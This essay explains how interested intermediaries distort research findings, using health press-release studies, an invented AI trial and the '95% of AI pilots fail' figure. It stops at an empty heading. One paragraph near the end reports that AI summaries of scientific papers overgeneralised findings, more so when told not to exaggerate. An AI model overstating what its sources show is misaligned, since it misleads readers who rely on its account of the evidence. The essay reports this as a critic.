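# How Interested Parties Reshape AI Research Findings Before They Reach the Public

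## From the research paper to the public

Few people outside the field of artificial intelligence (AI) read its research papers and technical reports. Most people who hear about a finding hear about it from a press officer, newsletter writer, consultant, salesperson, campaigner or minister. Their accounts always leave out detail. Some also change the finding, which benefits some of the people giving these accounts.

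An invented study and five later versions of its findings show how the changes build up. Researchers at a company that sells an AI writing assistant run a four-week trial at a British insurer. They give the assistant, which drafts replies to written enquiries, to a random half of 200 customer-service staff. Among the 80 people with less than a year in the job, those with the assistant close 14% more enquiries per hour than those without. Among the 120 experienced staff, the researchers find no clear difference. Nobody checks whether the replies are correct, and the researchers warn in the paper that four weeks cannot show whether the gain lasts.

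| Version | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract (the summary at the head of the paper) | "An AI assistant raised the output of less experienced support staff by 14%." | The experienced staff, the four weeks, the unchecked replies |
| Company blog post | "Our assistant makes support staff 14% more productive." | The words "less experienced" |
| Newsletter | "AI makes office workers 14% more productive." | Customer service, and the fact that the seller ran the trial |
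| Consultancy slide | "Generative AI: 14% productivity gain, worth £28 million a year to a firm of 5,000" | Any sign that the figure comes from one trial at one insurer |
| Headline | "AI to wipe out one in seven office jobs" | The trial itself, in which nobody measured jobs |

Only the last step looks outrageous compared with the one before it. The consultant may never have seen the paper, and the headline writer almost certainly has not.

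### What counts as a distortion

The *source document* is the paper, report or system card in which researchers first set out a finding. An *intermediary* is anyone who passes the finding on to people who will not read the original. In *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026) apply the term to doctors, who turn trial evidence into treatment advice. They warn that evidence "filtered through multiple layers of interpretation" can drift towards optimism about the drug. A *motivated intermediary* gains money, clients, votes, attention or support for a cause if people understand the finding in a particular way. With drugs, the seller usually has the strongest such interest. AI also has intermediaries who gain when a finding sounds frightening or makes the technology look useless.

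A *scope condition* is a limit on where a finding holds, such as the people, tasks, models or dates studied. "Less than a year in the job" and "written enquiries" are examples. A *caveat* is an explicit statement of what a study cannot show, like the warning about four weeks. Scope conditions are easy to lose because they are often only a word or two long. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example from health research. A paper linked fathers' conversations about weight with adolescents' dieting and unhealthy weight control. The version for the public changed "fathers" to "parents" and "adolescents" to "kids", and it raised the possibility that such talk causes eating disorders.

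*Distortion* is a change that leads a reader to believe something the source document does not support. Leaving out detail is not in itself distortion, since every summary does it. Simplifying, for instance, keeps the claim but makes it less precise, as when "about a seventh" replaces 14%, or "an AI assistant" replaces a particular model with a version number. Selecting means reporting some results and omitting others, and it can distort even when every reported statement is accurate. The abstract in the invented case is accurate, but a manager who reads it and buys the assistant for a department of veterans has drawn a conclusion the trial does not support.

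Re-describing a result is harder to catch. An intermediary puts the result into different words, each of them defensible, but the meaning changes. For example, enquiries closed per hour become "productivity", which most people would take to include the quality of the replies, though nobody in the trial measured quality. Misstating a result means making a claim that corresponds to nothing in the paper, such as the one-in-seven headline.

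*Spin* is reporting, intentional or not, that makes results look more favourable to one conclusion than the data allow. Medical researchers use the word mostly for reporting that makes a treatment look better than it is, but it applies equally to reporting that exaggerates danger or failure. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) includes the words "intentional or unintentional" in its definition, and *Spin in dental publications* (Cruz, Braga and colleagues, 2024) lists causes ranging from financial gain to ignorance. Proof of intent is rare. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) mentions one case, a drug company email with the subject line "spinning Serpell" (Serpell led the study). Its writer asked how to make a comparison "sound better than it looks on the graphs".

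### Faithful to the source, or true

The fair way to judge a retelling is to compare it with what its source supports, not with what later proved true. *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) measured how often health news went beyond the research, taking each journal paper as the baseline, "which is not to assume that peer reviewed publications are true". If a paper reported only that stress and wine drinking go together, a newspaper that claimed wine causes stress went beyond its source, even if wine does cause stress.

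A claim can therefore misreport its source and still be right. If office employment does fall by a seventh over the next five years, the headline will have been correct even though it misreported the study, and a reader who believed it because of the study will have been right by luck. A faithful report of a bad study can also misinform its readers.

Researchers who evaluate summarising software also separate faithfulness to a source from factual correctness. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) assessed both in one-sentence machine summaries of BBC articles. One program added the year 2016 to a summary about the London mayoral election. The year was correct, but the article did not give it. Maynez and colleagues accept true additions like this because good summarisers draw on what they already know. That is reasonable when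 readers want to know about the election, but it works badly in a sentence of the form "a study shows", because readers take the study as the reason to believe the rest. An intermediary who knows something that the study lacks can state it separately. Accepting additions is also risky, since more than 90% of the details that the software brought in from outside the articles were wrong.

Applying the test takes judgement because researchers may overstate their own results. The overstatement tends to matter most in the abstract, which Cruz and colleagues describe as the only part most readers choose to read. The comparison therefore has to be with the methods and the data, and the researchers' own summary has to be checked against them too. Sumner and colleagues instead compared claims with what the researchers had written in each paper, and noted that this probably made them undercount exaggeration.

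People also disagree about what a sentence claims. Researchers measure agreement with a score called kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Sumner and colleagues, who used a detailed protocol and spent three to four hours on each set of documents, reached 0.88. Two reviewers looking for spin in the study by Yavchitz and colleagues averaged 0.56, and the online workers recruited by Wührl and colleagues reached about 0.2. Training and time explain part of the gap, but a charge of distortion is still easiest to support when it concerns something a second reader can look up, such as whom the researchers studied or what they measured.

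### The documents and the numbers

A *preprint* is a paper that its authors post online before a journal has reviewed it, and some never go to a journal. Much AI research first appears this way. A *system card* is the document in which a laboratory, meaning an organisation such as OpenAI or Anthropic that builds AI models, reports tests of a new model. The company that hopes to sell the model therefore writes the main account of its faults. A *press release* is a short announcement that an institution sends to journalists in the hope of coverage. It nearly always puts the main claim in the title and first sentences. Only about half of the 70 releases on medical trials that Yavchitz and colleagues examined gave a link or a full reference to the paper, so a journalist who wanted to check one of the others had to search for the paper.

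A percentage depends on its *denominator*, the group it is a share of, so the same count can give different percentages. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language technology and found 1,574 whose authors all worked for companies. That is 2.7% of all the papers and 9.7% of the 16,226 with at least one company author. Both figures are correct, but readers who see 9.7% without its denominator may take it as a share of all the papers. A percentage change also depends on what it is measured against. In the invented trial, workers with the assistant produced 14% more per hour than colleagues without it, but the headline writer turned that gain into a share of all office jobs.

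A study covers a sample, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different number. A *confidence interval* is a range around the measured number that allows for this. Researchers usually give a 95% interval, which means that if they repeated the study many times and recalculated the range each time, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true value. If the interval around the 14% runs from 3% to 25%, the trial is compatible with anything from a gain barely worth the licence fee to a gain of a quarter. The interval allows only for chance differences between samples, not for the possibility that the insurer was unusual or that the researchers measured the wrong thing.

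### Who passes findings on, and what they gain

AI laboratories publicise their own research, which can bring them customers, investment, recruits and a say in regulation. Even an alarming test result can help them by making the model look powerful and the company look careful. Vendors, who sell tools built on the models, have a simpler interest in results that make the tools look worth buying.

Consultancies sell more advice when clients believe that AI is profitable, and also when they believe that most firms get it wrong without help. Banks earn fees and trading business from forecasts that move investors. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of research on AI in software development, notes several such interests behind its own evidence. GitHub funded the controlled studies of its coding assistant, Copilot, though the review still rates them as rigorous. McKinsey, the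 source of some widely quoted productivity estimates, sells AI transformation services. Stack Overflow, which surveys programmers about AI, runs a question-and-answer site whose business depends on how widely those programmers adopt it.

Newsletter writers and news outlets depend on attention and subscriptions, and surprising statistics bring in both. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) found that press releases and specialist science outlets generally changed findings less than general news outlets did. The study measured how closely their content matched the original findings, so some of the larger changes in general news may be honest simplification for a wider readership.

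Campaign groups need members, donations and changes in the law, and politicians need votes and something to promise or warn against. Either may want AI to look miraculous, worthless or deadly, depending on their cause. Some intermediaries work for hire. According to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, and most of the posts gave no hint of payment. Model Republic is an outlet of The Midas Project, a watchdog group that gains support from stories like this one, but Model Republic has put its data online so that readers can check its findings.

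### Why an interest is not proof

Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a substantial risk that a secondary interest, typically money, will unduly influence professional judgement. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest affects anyone's judgement, and Thompson considers most secondary interests legitimate within limits. Outsiders can rarely establish why someone made a particular decision, and the decision-makers do not always know themselves. Comparing two texts avoids this problem because it does not require knowing anyone's motives.

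The best figures on how interests affect research come from medicine, and they are mixed. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). Chiu and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether industry-sponsored papers contain more spin. Across 1,110 studies the ratio was 1.08, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.34. That range includes both no difference and a third more spin, so they could not establish whether sponsorship affects spin. Lisa Bero coauthored both reviews, so the difference between their results is unlikely to come from a dispute between opposing camps.

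Both results could hold if sponsors influence which studies are done but write them up about as honestly as everyone else. Consistent with this, Yavchitz and colleagues found spin in 45% of press releases on trials with commercial funding and 49% of the rest. But the Cochrane reviewers also found, in six papers, that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

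Bosten and Kleinberg found that more than one in three language-technology papers from 2024 had a company-affiliated author. They describe all of these papers as having a conflict of interest. That is correct on their definition and would make an alarming headline, but they also write that they do not regard such a conflict as a problem in itself. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes an article that called for AI policy to rest on scientific evidence. Five of that article's seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta, had commercial ties that it did not disclose. Readers of a political article would want to know about such ties, but the critique also calls them "conveniently hidden", which implies a motive that a missing disclosure cannot establish.

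Comparing texts doesn't work when a laboratory never publishes the finding. In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing four unnamed people, that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* adds that the company allegedly preferred to promote positive findings, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the scope of its economic research team, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, which reproduces the reply from WIRED. If the allegation is right, outsiders have no source document to compare anything with, and can go only on the company's interest and the word of people who are mostly unnamed.

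## What studies of health press releases found

In health research, the paper, the press release and the news story are usually all public, so researchers can compare them and count what changes. A group at Cardiff University, mostly psychologists, did this between 2014 and 2020 for well over a thousand press releases. They measured how claims became stronger between the paper and the newspapers, and checked whether careful wording reduced news coverage. They then rewrote press releases to see whether the news stories would change too. All of this work concerns medicine and psychology, not AI.

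### Where exaggeration enters

Sumner and colleagues (2014) gathered 462 press releases that 20 leading UK research universities issued in 2011 about published health studies. For each release they found the journal paper and any stories in the national press, 668 in all. The number of stories per release ranged from zero to ten.

The researchers looked for three kinds of exaggeration: in causal claims, in advice and in relevance to humans. Causal claims are a problem mainly in observational studies, which record what people do without assigning anyone to do it. If such a study links wine with a disease, wine may cause the disease, illness may lead people to drink, or drinkers may differ from other people in some other relevant way. Coders placed each document's main claim on a seven-step scale, which rose from no claim through a claim of no relationship, "associated with", "linked to", "might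 increase" and "can increase" to "increases". They read the title and first two sentences of press releases and news stories, and the abstract and discussion of papers. A release counted as exaggerated if its claim ranked higher on the scale than its paper's.

The coders sorted advice into four levels: none, hints, recommendations to professionals, and direct instructions to the reader. For studies of animals, cells or simulations, they checked whether the release referred to people when the paper had not.

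By these measures, releases exaggerated the advice in 40% of the 213 cases where the release or its related documents contained any, the causal claim in 33% of the 182 cases describing observational studies, and the relevance to humans in 36% of the 105 cases describing research on non-humans. News stories mostly followed the release. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the resulting stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The corresponding figures were 86% and 10% for the relevance of non-human research to humans, and 58% and 17% for advice.

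Sumner and colleagues also report these gaps as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 81% becomes odds of about 4.3 and 18% becomes odds of about 0.2. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of roughly 20 for causal claims. But 81% is only four and a half times 18%, so someone who reads "the odds were 20 times higher" as "20 times as often" inflates the result more than fourfold.

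The percentages also suggest that journalists and headline writers introduced perhaps three in ten of the overstated causal claims. Of about 105 stories with such claims, some 75 were based on releases that had already overstated them, and the other 30 or so on releases that had not.

Sumner and colleagues argue that most of the responsibility for exaggerated university press releases must lie with scientists, who usually help to draft the releases and have to approve them. They did not want their findings read as shifting the blame from journalists to press officers. In a preliminary survey, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own releases exaggerated.

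These findings do not prove that journalists copied the exaggeration. If a paper's wording invites exaggeration, a press officer and a reporter may each overstate the result independently, and their texts would then match even if the reporter never opened the release. Copying is more likely, though, because earlier research had identified press releases as the main source of science news, and the quotations and study details in these stories were consistent with that.

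### Repeating the study

The same group then coded 534 press releases from eight leading journals, including *The Lancet*, the *BMJ*, *Science* and *Nature*. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, found less exaggeration in these than in the university releases. Advice went beyond the paper in 23% of the journal releases, and causal claims did in 21%. Authors usually have less say over a journal's release than over their university's, so this result does not fit many scientists' assumption that they are the ones who restrain press officers. Sumner and colleagues suggest that journals may feel less need to compete for attention because reporters already follow their publication dates.

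*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) directly replicated the original study with 348 releases that the same 20 universities issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015. Two people coded every document. The three studies' findings on causal claims agree closely.

| Study | Press releases | Causal claim stronger than in the paper | News overstated when the release was | News overstated when the release was not |
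|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner and colleagues, 2014 | 20 universities, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Sumner and colleagues, 2016 | Eight journals, 2011 | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| Bratton and colleagues, 2019 | The same 20 universities, 2014 and 2015 | 27% | 82% | 16% |

The result for advice did not hold up. News stories gave exaggerated advice in 49% of cases when the release had done so and in 60% when it had not, a difference that could easily be chance. Bratton and colleagues attributed this to how they had defined exaggerated advice. If a study links chocolate with a lower risk of disease, a responsible press officer may warn readers not to overindulge, but the coders had to count that warning as exaggeration because it was not in the paper. Advice written for doctors also has to change when it is given to patients. The 40% figure for advice, the largest of the three in the 2014 study, therefore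 probably includes a good deal of sensible writing.

News stories were still far more likely to exaggerate a study's relevance to humans when the press release did (72%, against 9% when it did not), but the share of releases that did so had fallen from 36% to 21%. Some researchers and press officers had told the Cardiff group that they left animals out of releases to avoid drawing attention to their laboratories. From May 2014, most of the 20 universities signed the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, which committed them to mentioning animals in their press releases. Bratton and colleagues think this probably caused the fall.

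Groups outside Cardiff have found similar results, which matters because the Cardiff studies share coders, methods and some of the same universities. A Dutch team, Schat and colleagues, matched 129 university press releases with 185 news articles and again found that the articles were more likely to exaggerate when the press releases did. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, a 2018 analysis of the news pages that Germany's official medical journal runs for doctors, also reports frequent causal interpretations of observational research.

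### Whether exaggeration or caution affects coverage

Press officers might still exaggerate if it brought coverage, but the 2014 study found no statistically significant differences in *news uptake*, the share of press releases that lead to at least one news story. Uptake was 57% for releases with overstated causal claims and 50% for the rest. The differences for exaggerated advice and for animal research were not significant either.

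"No evidence of a benefit" is a fair description of each test, but the tests were too small to rule one out. For causal claims in the 2014 study, the interval for the difference ran from 9 points lower uptake to 22 points higher. Exaggerated releases had slightly higher uptake in all six comparisons in the 2014 study and its replication, by between 1 and 12 points. Results for the journal releases were inconsistent: uptake was higher with overstated causal claims (66% against 49%) and lower with exaggerated advice (34% against 53%). In the Netherlands, Schat and colleagues found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news, with an interval from 1.02 to 2.04. Bratton and colleagues report that result but conclude that exaggeration appears to bring no benefit in coverage, although a small benefit fits the figures about as well. The Cardiff group wanted press officers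 to change their habits, and the most persuasive thing it could tell them is that they would lose no coverage by being accurate.

The best evidence for the group's view comes from an experiment in which trainee journalists judged press releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither affected which stories the trainees picked. They said they chose mainly by the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience.

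Caveats were rare in real press releases. When Sumner and colleagues pooled the university and journal data in 2016, they found caveats beside about 15% of explicit advice and 14% of causal or correlational claims. News outlets covered 63% of releases with a caveat about cause and 47% of those without one. For caveats about advice, the figures were 48% with and 56% without, though only 29 releases had such a caveat. Press officers may also add caveats mostly when they are already sure of news interest, which would make caveats seem to attract more coverage than they do.

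News stories were more likely to mention a limit on the causal claim when the press release did (46%) than when it did not (10%).

### From 28% to 13%

The 2014 paper came out in December, between the two half-years that the replication covered. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, used this timing to check whether press offices had changed. They added releases from the *BMJ*, which had published the 2014 paper, and kept only observational studies whose authors had not made a causal claim. That left 98 releases and 322 news stories. They also simplified the definition of overstatement to include only "can cause" and outright causal statements, because earlier work had shown that readers don't reliably distinguish "linked to" from "might increase".

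In the first half of 2014, 28% of releases overstated the cause. In the first half of 2015, 13% did. Overstatement in the news fell from 30% to 20%, which was not statistically significant. If news copies press releases, a halving at the source might seem to call for a halving in the news, but Bratton and colleagues show why it does not. Across both years, roughly 70% of stories overstated the cause when the release did, and roughly 15% did so when the release was sound. The expected share of overstated news is a weighted average of those two rates:

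- 2014: 0.70 × 28% + 0.15 × 72% = 19.6% + 10.8%, or about 30%
- 2015: 0.70 × 13% + 0.15 × 87% = 9.1% + 13.1%, or about 22%

Each 10-point fall in the percentage of releases that overstate findings should lower the percentage of overstated news stories by only about 5.5 points, because some journalists already tone down overstated releases and some stories based on sound releases still overstate. If every release were sound, 15% of stories would still overstate the findings.

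The calculation assumes that the wording of the release causes the difference between 70% and 15%, and that both kinds of release get equal coverage. It shows that the news figures are compatible with an effect of press releases, but not that there was one, because with so few stories a fall of eight points is hard to distinguish from no fall.

The paper's influence on press offices is harder still to establish. The rate was 19% in 2011, 28% in 2014 and 13% in 2015, though the 2011 sampling differed a little. Perhaps 2014 was an unusually bad year and 2015 a return to normal. The researchers were also assessing the impact of their own work, and the coders knew the study's aim, although software had removed references to the year from the texts. Bratton and colleagues say that chance or other changes could explain the fall.

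About 40% of the 168 journal papers on observational research already made causal claims, so those papers had to be excluded from the analysis.

### The randomised trial

Observational data cannot show whether better press releases produce better news, so Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine UK press offices at journals, universities and funders agreed to send them their health releases just before publication. The team randomly assigned 312 releases to four groups.

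For one group of press releases, the researchers suggested aligning the headline and main claims with the evidence. Claims from observational studies would use "may" or "is associated with", and claims from experiments would use direct wording such as "increases". This sometimes made the wording stronger, but nearly three-quarters of the releases described observational research. For another group, they suggested adding a sentence on what the study design could show, for example that the study was observational and so could not establish that wine caused the cancer. A third group received both suggestions. For the control group, they suggested only a harmless synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press offices could refuse the suggestions, and they accepted 41% of the changes to headlines, 60% of those to main claims and 59% of the added statements.

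The team then coded 2,257 news stories and analysed them in two ways. An *intention-to-treat* analysis compares the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not the press offices took the suggestions. An *as-treated* analysis ignores the groups and sorts releases by their published wording.

| Outcome in the news | Intention to treat | As treated |
|---|---|---|
| Headline matches the evidence | 56% v 52% | 60% v 32% |
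| Main claim matches the evidence | 62% v 60% | 67% v 39% |
| Story says whether the study can show cause | 15% v 10% | 20% v under 1% |

In the intention-to-treat analysis, only the headline difference is statistically significant, and it came almost entirely from the group that received both suggestions. The as-treated differences are large, and a press officer might be tempted to lead with them in a release about this trial.

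Comparing releases by their final wording does not prove cause, because it discards the randomisation. Random assignment makes groups alike, apart from chance, in everything except the suggestions. Press officers who issue a cautious headline may differ from the rest in other ways. They may work on tentative findings that any competent reporter would describe cautiously, or send their releases to more careful journalists. The news would then match the evidence more often even if nobody copied the wording. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that the link is easy to explain, since journalists read press releases.

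The randomised comparison gave a weak result largely because the groups ended up so similar. Many press offices wrote cautiously before the researchers suggested anything, perhaps because they knew they were being watched or because offices willing to join such a trial were already improving. In the releases as issued, 76% of headlines matched the evidence in the groups with alignment suggestions and 70% in the others. If wording had the full 28-point effect that the as-treated figures imply, this 6-point difference would shift news headlines by less than 2 points. The observed shift in news headlines was 4 points. A result that small is compatible with either a strong or a modest effect of wording.

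The as-treated evidence is more convincing for the explicit statements about cause. News stories almost never contained one unless the release did, and it is hard to see where else they would have got it. Even when the release contained one, only 20% of stories did.

With or without alignment suggestions, 55% of releases made the news. The interval around the odds ratio, 0.7 to 1.3, is consistent with coverage of about 46% to 61% in the groups with suggestions. Because the groups barely differed in wording, this comparison had little chance of detecting whether cautious wording reduces coverage. The as-treated comparison has a larger difference in wording but is weaker evidence about cause. Its coverage rates for aligned and unaligned releases were two percentage points apart, and releases with a statement about cause made the news more often than those without one (66% against 52%). That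 last result surprised Adams and colleagues. Together with the trainee-journalist experiment, it makes a large loss of coverage from cautious wording unlikely.

### Spin in the abstract and its effect on readers

Cardiff's method takes the journal paper as the starting point, but a French team also checked the papers' abstracts for spin. Yavchitz and colleagues compared press releases on 70 randomised trials with the conclusions of the papers' abstracts, and found spin in 40% of the abstracts and 47% of the releases. Spin appeared in 93% of the releases for trials whose abstracts had it, and in 17% of the rest. After the researchers adjusted for the journal and the size of the trial, spin in the abstract was the only factor still associated with spin in the release. They found news coverage for 41 of the trials. Of these, 17 had spin in the abstract, and in 16 of those cases the same spin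 appeared in both the release and the news story.

Spin also changed how readers interpreted the trials. Independent pairs of assessors judged the treatment beneficial in 54% of cases after reading the full papers and 79% after reading the press releases. The sample is small, and judging spin is partly subjective. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, a 2026 analysis, still found spin in 25 of 71 reports on treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. The most common form was optimistic language about unfavourable results, such as calling a non-significant finding "encouraging".

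Only two of the 35 reports that Chiu and colleagues reviewed in 2017 tested how spin affects readers. One was *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), a trial by Isabelle Boutron, who also co-wrote the French study, and others. In it, 300 clinicians who were trial investigators and grant reviewers each read an abstract about a cancer treatment, half in its original spun version and half in a rewritten one. Those who read the spun version rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 (confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trials as slightly less rigorous, so some of them may have sensed that something was wrong.

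In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) rewrote 30 real news stories to remove spin, then gave 900 members of an online patient community one story each. Readers of the stories with spin rated the treatment as more likely to help patients, by 1.7 points for laboratory and animal research, 1.8 for early human trials and 2.3 for large randomised trials.

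Those differences reflect more than the removal of spin, because the researchers also added warnings to the rewritten stories, for example that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for patients. A neutral story without the warning would probably have scored somewhere in between. The volunteers were also unusual. The team emailed 80,763 people to recruit 900, and more than four-fifths of the volunteers were women. One author, Gary Schwitzer, came from HealthNewsReview.org, a project that grades health journalism and rates most of it unsatisfactory. Random assignment protects the comparison from any wish to find that spin matters, but such a wish could have influenced the choice of warnings.

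Readers may be less swayed by overstated conclusions when they can see the numbers. In a Japanese trial, 567 primary care doctors read abstracts that reported the main result properly, with or without an overstated conclusion. Overstatement made no significant difference to how well the doctors thought the treatment worked, and they rated the overstated conclusions about one point out of ten less valid than the sound ones. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) later examined which of these doctors judged the conclusions best. Those who had led clinical research were better at marking down an overstated conclusion, but they also marked down sound ones. Only half of them gave a sound abstract a score of five or more out of ten, against about six in ten of the others.

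### Press releases on brain injury

Chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE) is a brain disease found in people with a history of repeated blows to the head, including American football players. In *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, Eagle and Sherry (2026) compared 61 university press releases on CTE with the papers' abstracts. They scored words like "associated" as 0, words like "suggests" or "linked" as 1, and words like "causes", "increases" or "effect" as 2, then averaged the scores in each text. The release scored higher than the abstract in 39 of the 61 cases (64%).

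That 64% is not comparable with Cardiff's 33%. Cardiff's coders read the main claim, whereas Eagle and Sherry counted words anywhere in the text, so a sentence reporting that something did *not* increase would earn two points. They also counted any excess over the abstract, however small. The release with the biggest gap, from Indiana University, contained a single causal word.

Eagle and Sherry call a release "severe" spin if the gap between it and its abstract is far above the sample average, "cautious" if far below it, and "accurate" if near it. But the average release was stronger than its abstract, so a release with a typical degree of overstatement counts as "accurate". Boston University issued more than half of the sample, including four of the five severe releases and six of the eight cautious ones.

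Eagle and Sherry write that it is premature to say that repeated head impacts cause CTE, so a scoring system that treats causal words as spin favors their own position. They may still be right about the releases. Their data support the conclusion that university publicity on CTE tends to be somewhat firmer than the abstracts, with wide variation in both directions, which is milder than the "significant concern" in their closing section.

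### How far the findings carry over to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that reporters tend to repeat claims as strongly as press releases word them. Sumner and colleagues attribute this to pressure on newsrooms to produce more copy in less time, a pressure that is not limited to health reporting. The percentages, however, describe British universities and journals, mostly between 2011 and 2017, and none of the studies gives a rate for AI.

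The Cardiff method measures exaggeration by comparing publicity with a peer-reviewed paper, but much AI research appears as a preprint or a company's own report, which is a weaker baseline. If a laboratory exaggerates in its report and repeats the claim in its publicity, the method records no exaggeration. Peer review does not reliably prevent exaggeration, as the causal claims in 40% of the papers Bratton and colleagues studied show. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) also cites an analysis of some 2.4 million biomedical abstracts in which promotional adjectives became significantly more common between 1985 and 2020. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues that AI researchers are central to producing hype, though this is an argument about the field rather than a measurement.

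Medical press releases at least give reporters basic information about the research they describe. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) announced a study of health advice from chatbots, and its notes to editors named the funder, gave the peer-review status and linked to a labelling scheme for press releases. No rule requires an AI company to include these details in a blog post about its own model.

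Studies of health press releases give mixed evidence on whether AI laboratories exaggerate more than universities. Rates of exaggeration were lower at journals, where authors have less influence over the release. This suggests that AI laboratories might exaggerate more, since their researchers, publicists and sales staff all work for one company. But Yavchitz and colleagues found no association between spin and commercial funding, and no difference between releases by press officers and by others. Competition for attention, which AI laboratories and universities both face, may matter more than who funds the research.

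AI claims also go wrong in different ways from health claims. Much AI research is experimental, so confusing correlation with cause is less often the main danger. Generalizing from animals to people is a closer parallel, because it resembles generalizing from an artificial test to an ordinary workplace. Cardiff's scales measure how strong a claim is, not how optimistic, so they would work as well for a claim that AI destroys jobs as for a claim that it raises output. A count based on the medical definition of spin would miss distortions that make AI seem frightening and those that dismiss it.

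Wording probably affects news coverage even less for a famous AI company than for a university. If reporters choose stories by topic and audience, as the trainees said they did, a new model from a leading laboratory will make the news even if the laboratory describes it carefully. The company can also publish directly to the public, so readers see its wording without a journalist in between.

Chatbots have become another intermediary between researchers and the public since the Cardiff group collected its data. According to Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* (2025), Dutch and British researchers found that AI summaries of scientific papers overgeneralised results far more often than the original authors or expert reviewers did. Newer models overgeneralised more than older ones, and instructions not to exaggerate made the problem worse. Models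 have changed a great deal since then, so the rates may be out of date. The problem has also become harder to measure, because press releases stay online, where anyone can compare them with the papers, while a chatbot's summary is usually seen only by the person who asked for it.

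## The claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail

The Cardiff researchers could check health stories against journal papers. But the best-known statistic about AI in business comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a 26-page report that no journal reviewed and that few people could easily get when the statistic became famous. The team worked with Project NANDA, a group linked to the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). NANDA builds software to connect *AI agents*, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The team examined what companies were getting for their spending on generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that write text or code. The public heard that 95% of company *pilots* (small trials before full adoption) fail.

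### What the researchers counted

Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. Their main chart tracks two kinds of tool through three stages. General-purpose tools include ChatGPT and Copilot, and custom tools are those a firm builds or buys for a particular job. The first three rows below come from the chart, and the last row is the third divided by the second.

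| Stage | General-purpose tools | Custom tools |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Organisations that ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Organisations that put them to successful use | 40% | 5% |
| Successes as a share of organisations that ran a pilot | 80% | 25% |

The 95% figure comes from subtracting the 5% of organisations with successful pilots from 100%, which counts the 80% that never piloted a custom tool as failures. Of every 100 organisations, 20 ran a pilot and 5 of those succeeded, a success rate of 25%.

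The chart does not show what each percentage is a share of, as the technology analyst Raynovich complained in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*. The pilot and implementation figures are almost certainly shares of the same organisations, because Challapally and colleagues write that general-purpose chatbots go from pilot to implementation about 83% of the time. That is close to 40 divided by 50, or 80%, with rounding probably accounting for the gap, and the division makes sense only if both figures have the same base. So they did the right calculation for chatbots but left it out for custom tools.

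Even the 25% is a share of organisations, not of pilots. A firm that ran ten pilots and kept one would presumably count as a success. The interviewers asked executives how many pilots they had launched since January 2024 and how many were now running at scale. Those answers could have produced a failure rate for pilots, but the report does not include a tally of them.

The report by Challapally and colleagues defines success in two ways. A note under the chart counts a custom tool as successful if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity, profit and loss, or both. The appendix instead requires deployment beyond the pilot with measurable indicators, and says the researchers measured return on investment six months after the pilot. A tool that saves a little money every week could meet the second definition and miss the first. Under either definition,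 a company could still benefit from a tool counted as unsuccessful. Challapally and colleagues concede that six months may be too short for complex systems and may understate success.

### Two or three companies

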